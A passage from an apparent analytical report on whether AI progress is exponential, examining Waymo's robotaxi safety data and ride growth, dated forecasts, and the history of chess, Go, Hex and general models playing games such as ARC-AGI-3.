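The Waymo column comes from crash reports that federal law requires. The human column comes from police records for passenger cars in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate because the federal road safety agency estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

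*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85 per cent fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. So Waymo's advantage was about as large then as it is now, when its cars have driven 38 times as far. The early rate is based on about three crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's cars have since got better or worse. The two comparisons support a large and fairly constant lead, with no sign of a crash rate that keeps halving.

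The main check from outside Waymo is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurers' institute that has not yet passed peer review. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and anything that was not a crash on a public road with the automation running, which left 736. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

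The method's weak point is that someone has to read each case and judge what a reasonable person would do. Two of the three authors had to agree on each judgment. They call the approach unsustainable as crashes increase with mileage.

The results also vary by city. The institute found a rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, on a small sample, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's page shows a much larger reduction in San Francisco, with injury crashes 90 per cent lower, though the two figures cover different kinds of crash. In 2025 Waymo stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its page, although anyone can still download them. Waymo (2025) gave the reason that Californian records miss many crashes that damage only property, which makes human drivers there look better than they are. That may well be true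 of San Francisco, but it can't fully explain the difference from Los Angeles, which is also in California, unless the police in Los Angeles record more of these crashes.

There are other reasons for caution about these results. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Nearly half of Waymo's Californian miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 82 per cent, since the airbag figures show the same gap. Waymo also supplies the mileage figures itself. No rival publishes enough data for the same calculation, so the good results apply only to Waymo's cars.

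### Why the last errors are slow to remove

Human drivers have a serious crash only about once every 4.8 million miles, based on the rate in Waymo's table. Deaths are even rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads.

If a type of crash doesn't occur in n miles, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n per mile. Showing that a car is no deadlier than the average driver therefore takes about 270 million miles without a death, and one death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly concluded that firms would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions. Waymo has only now driven about the minimum distance, and its software changed many times along the way. Its serious-injury category contains about three crashes in total.

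Faults also get harder to find as the cars improve. Waymo's 3.35 million test miles in California in 2025 produced 174 disengagements to study. If its cars had failed once every million miles, the same testing would have produced about three. Each time a firm halves the failure rate, it has to drive twice as far to see as many failures as before, so exponential improvement in reliability requires exponential growth in testing.

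The faults that remain also tend to be the unusual ones. Suppose driving involves a million kinds of awkward situation, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A car that handles the thousand most common kinds still meets a situation it can't handle 48 per cent as often as a car that handles none. Handling the hundred thousand most common kinds cuts that to 16 per cent, so a hundred times as much work makes the car about three times as reliable. These numbers are invented, but real traffic does have many rare situations.

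Brooks saw a rare situation outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load from a lorry, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in its way. It eventually turned and drove off, and Brooks assumes a person working remotely told it to. Some rare situations continue to cause errors after attempts to fix them. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children in Austin, but more cases followed.

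This argument is not decisive, because engineers don't have to handle every situation separately. A system that learns from examples may learn a whole family of situations at once, and simulation can reproduce each rare event thousands of times. Waymo had driven more than 7 billion simulated miles by the end of 2018, but the disengagement record since then suggests that simulation has not eliminated the problem.

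### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of driverless cars are unusually easy to score because so many came with a date.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not by 2017, nor by January 2026 |
| July 2016 | BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | Did not happen |
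| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheel or pedals in a taxi service in 2021 | Did not happen |
| January 2018 | Brooks | No taxi service in a big American city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Waymo offers something close to it; Brooks disputes that it counts |
| April 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| October 2025 | Musk | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Target cut in November to doubling a fleet of about 30 |

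Brooks keeps a longer list of twenty predictions by executives, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen had reached their deadlines by January 2026, and by his count none had come true, even late. He chose the predictions himself, so they are not a random sample, and the list leaves out firms that made none. In December 2025, Tesla's Austin service, which had begun that year, still had an employee in the front passenger seat on paid rides.

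The disengagement data make the executives' mistake easy to understand. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose ninefold between 2015 and 2018. At the same pace, the figure would have reached about 420,000 in 2023, but it was 17,311.

Brooks's own forecasts have done much better, partly because in most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, so he could be wrong only if it happened sooner. He predicted no limited driverless taxi service before 2021 and no service in ten large American cities before 2025, and neither came earlier. He considers his forecasts slightly too optimistic overall. By July 2026, Waymo counted more than ten cities where anyone could hail one of its cars.

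Brooks's 2032 forecast is the real test of his pessimism, and on an ordinary reading it was eight years too late. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had said would take until 2032. But he puts such cases in a separate category, which he calls hemming and hawing, because the cars rely on people passengers never see. He says that when he made the forecast, a self-driving car meant one that needed no further human input after being told where to go.

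The disagreement is about what counts as driving. On the scale engineers use, from the standards body SAE International, a Level 4 car does all the driving within set conditions, such as one city in good weather, and no human has to be ready to take over. The insurers' institute classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, and Kusano and colleagues describe them as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", since the person in the control centre only advises. Brooks answers that a Level 4 car was supposed to work without that advice. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the institute's is more useful for judging safety, because nobody at a distance can brake in time to prevent a crash. Brooks's is more useful for judging cost, because whatever a taxi firm pays people to look after the car reduces what it saves on a driver's wages.

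In March 2025 he predicted that the rate of human intervention would be the key measure of whether driverless taxis succeed in the United States over the next decade, because it will determine whether they make a profit. Driverless cars in the stronger sense, which can drive anywhere in any conditions without human input, are classed as Level 5, and the institute says they do not yet exist.

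## Is driverless taxi service spreading exponentially?

The number of paid rides a week is the simplest measure of how far Waymo's driverless taxi service has spread. In February 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana expected more than a million a week in the United States by the end of the year. She said of the growth, "This is an inflection point," according to Claims Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of the interview.

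### Weekly rides

Waymo announces its weekly ride count only when it passes a round number. The figures below for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and those for 2024 and 2026 come from Oh (2026), *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

| Date | Rides a week | Average gain per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | | |
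| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3,300 | 5.2 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 18,200 | 4.7 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 22,700 | 11 months |

The increase from 50,000 to 250,000 took 11 months. That is 2.32 doublings, or one every 4.7 months on average. The next doubling, from 250,000 to 500,000, also took 11 months.

Up to April 2025, Waymo's growth was as close to exponential as such rough data can show. If rides had grown by a constant factor from 10,000 to 250,000, they would have reached 50,000 (the square root of 10,000 × 250,000) halfway through the period, which is the figure Waymo reported in May 2024.

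The same test gives a different result for the next stretch, from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Growth by a constant factor would have given about 158,000 at the halfway point, while constant monthly gains would have given 275,000. The actual figure was 250,000, so growth over those 22 months was much closer to linear, though the monthly gain still rose by a quarter.

Extending the early trend gave a forecast that was far too high. eWeek noted that Waymo's rides had grown 25-fold in two years and said that at this rate the company would probably reach a million a week by early 2026, but it reached only 400,000.

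One sign of faster growth appeared in early 2026. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports "more than 400,000" rides a week at the start of February, and the company announced 500,000 less than two months later. If the first figure was exactly 400,000, rides were doubling about every six months. But it could have been 440,000, which would make the doubling time about ten months, so the interval is too short to show much.

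An S-curve drawn through the last three values in the table levels off at about 583,000 rides a week. That would be a poor forecast, because S-curves fitted this early usually level off too low and Waymo is still opening in new cities.

It does show that the figures so far fit a service close to its ceiling about as well as one that will keep growing.

In *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Reaching that target from March meant doubling in nine months, a little faster than the previous doubling. Alphabet's chief executive reported 500,000 rides a week in April (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) but gave no ride count in July (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). At the end of October the figure was still "more than 500,000" and the target was unchanged, according to TechCentral.ie's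 *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026).

If rides had kept doubling every 11 months, Waymo would have been providing about 780,000 a week by then. If weekly rides had grown by the same number each month, it would have been providing about 660,000. The true number may be well above the announced "more than 500,000", but a company with a public target would probably have announced 600,000 or 700,000 if it had reached them. Waymo would have had to double its rides in two months to hit the target from anywhere near 500,000.

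### Driverless miles

Waymo also publishes the total distance its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. The total was 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, and later updates show its growth by quarter. The September figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), the December figure from Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026), and the last two from Waymo itself.

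| Quarter | Total at the end | Miles added | Change in miles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 127 million | 31 million | |
| October–December 2025 | 170.7 million | 44 million | +41% |
| January–March 2026 | 220.6 million | 50 million | +14% |
| April–June 2026 | 271.3 million | 51 million | +2% |

The number of miles added each quarter had almost levelled off by mid-2026. The total nearly tripled in a year, a pace that would double it every eight months, but quarterly miles are a better guide because a running total keeps rising even when a service has stopped growing. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) calls 50 million miles a quarter a considerable rate of growth, but adding the same distance every quarter is linear growth.

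The table probably understates recent growth, partly because its total covers only five metropolitan areas and leaves out newer ones such as Miami, Dallas and Nashville. The March 2026 figure was also the first to include Atlanta, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Any miles Waymo's cars had driven there in 2025 would inflate the gain for January to March and make growth in the next quarter look flatter than it was.

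### The California filings

The best data come from California, where Waymo must report its monthly trips to the Public Utilities Commission whether or not the numbers are favorable. California also accounted for about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in spring 2026.

*Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim's peer-reviewed study of the filings, found that trips grew by an average of 15 per cent a month from August 2023 to December 2025, equivalent to doubling about every five months. Growth reached 50 per cent a month in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco.

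Growth in 2026 has been much slower. Hubbard counts 4.08 million rides in the third quarter, 3 per cent fewer than in the second. September set a monthly record of 1,528,823 rides, 50 per cent more than in September 2025. At that rate rides double in about 20 months. CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025) reports 876,000 trips in May 2025, and growth from then to September 2026 also implies a doubling time of 20 months.

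Meanwhile, the share of the cars' Californian miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter to 47.9 per cent in the third. These empty miles include driving to pick someone up, waiting and repositioning. Abdelhalim found that the share of miles with a passenger had risen from 36 per cent in the first month of service to between 55 and 57 per cent from mid-2025, so the third-quarter rise in empty miles reversed a good part of several years' improvement. Abdelhalim also cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a passenger.

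### Why growth slowed

One explanation is that Waymo took its cars off the freeways in May 2026 and began bringing them back only at the end of July. Weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Before the third-quarter data came out, Hubbard proposed testing this explanation by checking whether rides rebounded and whether the average ride got longer again. Both happened, with the average ride increasing from 3.93 miles to 4.25.

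This is good evidence that the pause caused much of the summer dip. The pause explains the longer slowdown much less well, because an earlier analysis on Hubbard's site found that growth was already slowing in the first quarter, before the pause. September's weekly rate was also only 8 per cent above April's.

Another possibility is that Waymo is running out of new customers in the areas it already serves. The rise in empty miles fits this, since a growing fleet with too few riders would spend more time driving empty. But Waymo may also have been moving cars into position for new areas, or spreading them less efficiently while only part of the freeway network was open. Hubbard lists all three explanations and says the filings can't distinguish between them.

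The third explanation is that Waymo lacked cars or permission to use them. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95 to 96 per cent of its ride requests in California in every quarter of 2025, which suggests that few customers went without a ride. However, people who see a long wait or a high fare may never make a request, so these figures could miss some unmet demand.

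Permits limited where Waymo could grow. In mid-August the commission approved its expansion across 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. The commission's letter, CPUC (2026), also covers Waymo's request to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The number of census tracts in Waymo's filings more than tripled, from 1,796 to 6,298, though Hubbard warns that this shows where Waymo reports, not where people took rides. If each new area fills up within a year or two, Waymo will grow in steps as regulators open more territory, and its overall pace will depend on how often they do so.

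Fleet size limits progress toward the million-ride target in any case. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, up from more than 3,000 the previous December. At least 2,100 of the 3,800 were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If those cars provided nearly all of California's 357,000 weekly rides, each averaged at most about 170 a week, or 24 a day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take at least 5,900 cars.

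If demand is close to its ceiling, rides in long-served neighbourhoods will stay flat even when waits get shorter and fares fall. If the supply of cars and permits is limiting growth, rides will climb quickly in newly opened areas, and adding cars to old ones will bring in more riders. Outsiders cannot check either prediction because Waymo redacts the number of trips in each tract.

The freeway explanation can soon be tested again. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. If freeways matter as much as the summer suggests, rides should fall again and recover when the ban ends. A storm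 complicates the comparison, because flooding also led Waymo to pause its San Francisco service on 18 November, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### Rival firms

Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, was still growing when its taxi service collapsed. Both companies reported record numbers of trips in California in early 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Despite mounting opposition, the Bay Area’s robotaxis keep racking up the miles*. Cruise lost its permits after a pedestrian accident that October, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. Nobody could have predicted the accident or General Motors' decision from Cruise's trip numbers.

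Tesla and Zoox are far behind Waymo. Tesla began making its Cybercab, a car designed as a driverless taxi, in small numbers in April 2026, but the cars were not yet picking up passengers in mid-June, according to Sherwood News. News of Zoox's first paid rides came in August. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Waymo still ran the only paid commercial robotaxi service in California, despite reports suggesting otherwise.

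The only other driverless taxi services of similar size are in China. Baidu, the search company, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides by its Apollo Go taxis in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 a week that October. Waymo had reached 250,000 a week six months earlier. Apollo Go's total rides had roughly tripled in a year, equivalent to doubling every seven or eight months. Two smaller Chinese firms, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had about a thousand driverless taxis at the start of 2026, and Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of the year. These figures show fast growth in China up to the start of 2026, but they don't show whether it has since slowed, as Waymo's has.

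### The share of all rides, and plans for 2027

Driverless taxis still provide a tiny share of ride-hailing trips. Lyft provided about 235 million rides in the second quarter of 2025 and has roughly a quarter of the American market, which implies a total of more than 900 million trips. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week come to 6.5 million a quarter, or about 0.7 per cent. This is a rough estimate, but even a large error would leave the share at around 1 per cent.

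Oh reports that JPMorgan forecasts Waymo will have 7 per cent of the American market by 2030, a tenfold rise in about four years. If the market stayed the same size, Waymo's rides would have to double about every 14 months. They grew faster than that in the year to March 2026 but are now growing more slowly in California.

Such growth requires many more cars. Oh mentions reports that Hyundai may supply Waymo with 50,000, but gives no delivery dates. Waymo plans to carry its first passengers in Madrid in 2027 and in Toronto in 2028. Uber, which offers rides in other firms' driverless cars, expects to have about 700 on its platform at the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBER CEO Targets 700 Fully Driverless Vehicles By Year-End*. Waymo's count already includes many of these cars, since Waymo has more than 500 in Austin and Atlanta, where customers book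 them through Uber.

For now, investors are paying for the expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division's revenue rose by only 8 per cent, although Waymo's rides in California rose by 53 per cent. The division includes other businesses, so its accounts don't show what Waymo earns or loses on each ride. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says that driverless rides on its platform are less profitable than rides with a human driver, and that catching up will take time.

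## What does progress in game-playing programs show?

Progress is easier to measure in chess programs than in driverless cars, where the roads, the vehicles and the amount of human help keep changing. The rules of chess have stayed the same for as long as computers have existed, and a standard scale measures players' strength. Programs have played chess for more than sixty years, long enough to show whether their progress ever changed pace.

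### The Elo scale

The Elo system gives each player a rating and converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A and B are the two ratings, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that the chess program Stockfish was rated 3,547 in July 2021, and that Magnus Carlsen was rated 2,882 in May 2014, the highest rating any person had reached. Under the Elo formula, this 665-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.02 per game, or two points in a hundred games, for instance by drawing four and losing the rest.

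That number is approximate because ratings only measure players relative to one another. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any predicted result. The strongest programs now play mostly other programs, so nobody can measure the gap between their ratings and human ratings very precisely.

A gap of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and a gap of 120 means two for every one. A program that gains 40 Elo points a year therefore doubles this ratio against a fixed opponent every three years. Its expected share of the points follows a logistic S-curve and takes twenty years to rise from 9 to 91 per cent.

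### Chess from 1957 to today's engines

In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program, running on an IBM mainframe, could play a full game of chess. Ten years later a program called MacHack entered a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. By 1980 the best programs had ratings of around 2,000, well above an average player but below a professional. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. According to Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 3,558 in July 2020. Ratings therefore rose by about 39 points a year from 1980 to 2020.

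Other estimates are similar. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared several rating lists and historical estimates and concluded that chess programs had improved by around 50 rating points a year for four decades. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 37.6 points a year across 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between programs at the World Computer Chess Championship after that.

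Chess programs showed no unusual jump in 1997. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked for jumps in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found none worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest, in 2008, was worth four years, and it came when the Swedish testers moved to faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Deep Blue's win was a turning point for the public because chess programs, which had been improving steadily, passed the level of the best human.

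Meanwhile, the computing power that chess programs used grew by 38 per cent a year, doubling about every two years and increasing more than a hundred-million-fold over the whole period. The rating rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

A chess program's speed has to multiply for its rating to rise by a steady amount, mainly because the program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves that widens at every step. If each player had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead a million. Grace cites an estimate that a chess program has to run six times as fast to see one move further. In the 1970s the designer of a chess machine called Belle played versions of it against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they looked, and found that each extra move was worth about 200 rating points. Together,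 these figures imply a gain of about 257 points for every tenfold increase in speed. The gain per extra move shrank once ratings passed 2,000.

### How much of the gain came from faster computers

Thompson and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess. By their figures, ratings rose 37.6 points a year, and growth in computing power alone would have accounted for about 34 of those points. They report that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation between programs, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, including better algorithms. Grace estimates that hardware was responsible for only about half of the gain, though she calls the evidence very noisy.

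The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. Computers got faster and chess algorithms got better over the same decades, so a statistical fit of rating against computing power attributes the gains from both to computing power. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation by citing engineers' experiments showing that more computing power improves play. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from computing power.

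Running old software on new machines helps separate the effects of better hardware and better software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gave the 2013 version of Stockfish eight times the computing power, about as much as a good home computer had gained by 2021. The old version improved by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 or 631 points, depending on the measure, so hardware accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the 2021 version.

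Whether chess progress counts as linear depends on the unit. When CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, described the rise in chess ratings as linear, some readers replied that it was an exponential rise in quality. They have a point. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that the rating is proportional to the logarithm of another standard measure of playing strength. But a linear rise in ratings means that this other measure grows at a constant percentage rate, so neither unit shows an increasing growth rate.

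### Go and the question of a jump

Go was much harder for computers than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. It is also hard to tell from a Go position who is ahead.

In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. At the end of that year, a Go program with an 11-stone head start beat only two of three young trainees, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

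Grace found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, needing one fewer extra stone each year against the same opponent. The gains were uneven. In the Ing Challenge, an annual contest against teenage trainees, the record went from a 17-stone handicap to 13 in a single year, and another time it did not change for three years. The early ratings are unreliable because few programs played in human tournaments.

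In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a position by playing thousands of quick games from it to the end, rather than by fixed rules. The program spends more of its time on the moves that win most often. Go programs soon reached advanced amateur strength on a small 9 × 9 board. On the full board they kept improving but still needed extra stones to beat professionals.

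AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, combined tree search with two neural networks, one that proposed promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. AlphaGo Zero, which followed that October, learned only by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. That result is equivalent to a rating lead of about 360 points, or more than four years of progress at the average rate of 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found for Go.

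Some experts had expected programs to beat the best Go players much sooner than Hut did. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the recent trend and forecast that this would happen in four years, which was only a year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had just essentially solved a form of two-player poker, predicted it would take five years at most. But progress had slowed between Yamashita's forecast and AlphaGo, so the same extrapolation in 2015 would probably have given a later date.

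### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more. AI Impacts (2015) checked 38 technology trends, mostly ones that looked likely to contain jumps, and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. It found none in chess, and none in image recognition from AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough. Its published cases do not include Go, but one can roughly apply its definition there.

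DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs. That corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points, or 13 years of progress at the average rate of 84 points a year, which would make it a moderate jump. The true number of years could be higher, because the average includes AlphaGo's own gains, or lower, because a winning rate so close to 100 per cent gives only a rough estimate of the lead.

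AlphaGo also had more computing power than its rivals. The version with the 99.8 per cent record ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips, which do far more arithmetic than ordinary processors. Suppose this gave it a hundred times the computing power of the programs it beat. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase is worth 246 points in Go, so the hardware would account for about 490 of the 1,080 points. The remaining 590 points equal seven years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' threshold. Hardware alone would explain the whole lead only if AlphaGo had about 25,000 times the computing power of its rivals.

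The factor of a hundred is a guess, and older programs might not have gained that much from it. Grace cites experiments in which each doubling of a Go program's computing power added fewer points than the last. Similarly, when DeepMind tested a version of AlphaGo spread over many machines, with 22 times as many graphics chips, it beat the single-machine version in 77 per cent of games, a lead of only about 210 points. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* argues that the history of computer Go should make AlphaGo seem at least slightly less sudden. That seems right, but the adjustment should be small, since hardware explains less than half of AlphaGo's lead over older programs even on generous assumptions.

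The size of AlphaGo's jump also depends on which years set the trend. AlphaGo came several years early compared with the average rate of progress since the 1970s, but about on time compared with the faster progress after 2006, which Yamashita's forecast used. Progress in Go looks more like a series of S-curves than a smooth exponential, with gains from tree search leveling off shortly before neural networks took over.

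The same approach had a much smaller effect on chess. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, had a rating of just under 3,500 in 2017, close to those of the best conventional programs of the time. This was near the existing trend line, although Princeton CITP's readers had objected that AlphaZero broke the trend. Go programs had more to gain because the older methods had been so weak at judging a position.

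### A controlled test with Hex

Historical records mix changes in hardware, software and opponents. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, held the software fixed and varied only the computing power and the difficulty of the game. He used Hex, whose difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. In Hex, two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

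Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play some 700 million games to rate them. An existing program can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so he also knew the highest level of play possible.

On every board, networks with very little computing power played no better than random. Beyond a certain amount, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 points until the network reached perfect play. In this range, a network with twice the computing power of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a 13 × 13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9 × 9 board.

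Play improved smoothly with computing power, without the spike in strength that Jones had thought might occur when a network discovered a key insight. He cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple, though other researchers have found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold computing power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 200 | Deep Blue team's planning estimate |
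| Chess | 209 | 2013 Stockfish given eight times the power |
| Chess | 242 | 31 programs, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) |
| Go | 246 | 104 programs (Thompson and colleagues) |
| Hex | 500 | Training runs with fixed software (Jones) |

The Hex figure measures computing power used in training, while the chess figures measure computing power used during play, so they are not strictly comparable. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in fields like these to slow if chips stop getting cheaper as fast as they used to.

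### Atari, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2

After 2015, researchers moved on to games with hidden information, many players or continuous action. Their developers reported the following results.

| Game | Result | Restrictions | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2015 | DeepMind's program scored more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games | It learned each game separately, from scratch | About 38 days of play per game; the tester had about two hours |
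| Poker, 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands | Players started every hand with the same number of chips | Eight days of play against itself on one 64-core server |
| StarCraft II, January 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each | One map, one of the three races, and no need to move a camera around the map | Up to 200 years of play per version |
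| Dota 2, April 2019 | OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 | 17 of the game's more than 100 characters | About 45,000 years of play in ten months |

Developers later relaxed some of these restrictions. By October 2019, AlphaStar could play all three races through a camera view and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. The amount of practice is more informative than the ranking. Someone who has played Dota 2 for 10,000 hours has had about fourteen months of continuous play, and OpenAI Five needed roughly 40,000 times as much. Each program could play only one game. The results show that one family of methods could learn a large class of games, given enough simulated practice, but a growth rate can't be calculated from these separate results.

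### General models that play games

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT learn mostly from text and are not built for any particular game. They were weak at chess until recently. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs data science contests, held a chess tournament for eight such models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, and Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at around 1,200. An average player is rated about 1,500, and the best specialised programs of 1980 were rated about 800 points higher than o3.

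By mid-2026 general models could finish long video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer. The model also completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended, so it cannot have learned the game from written guides.

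ARC-AGI-3 is a more systematic test of playing unfamiliar games. Its creator, ARC Prize, released it in March 2026. Its turn-based puzzles come with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public.

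When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with the same standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. With a different harness, it scored 99.9 per cent.

The difference is mostly due to memory. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the notes the model writes, and drops the oldest part of the record when it grows too long. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When its engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.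 The company had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra confirm that the harness matters a great deal.

ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the improvement on it in six months was very large. Astra relied partly on unusually compact notes written in its own shorthand. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

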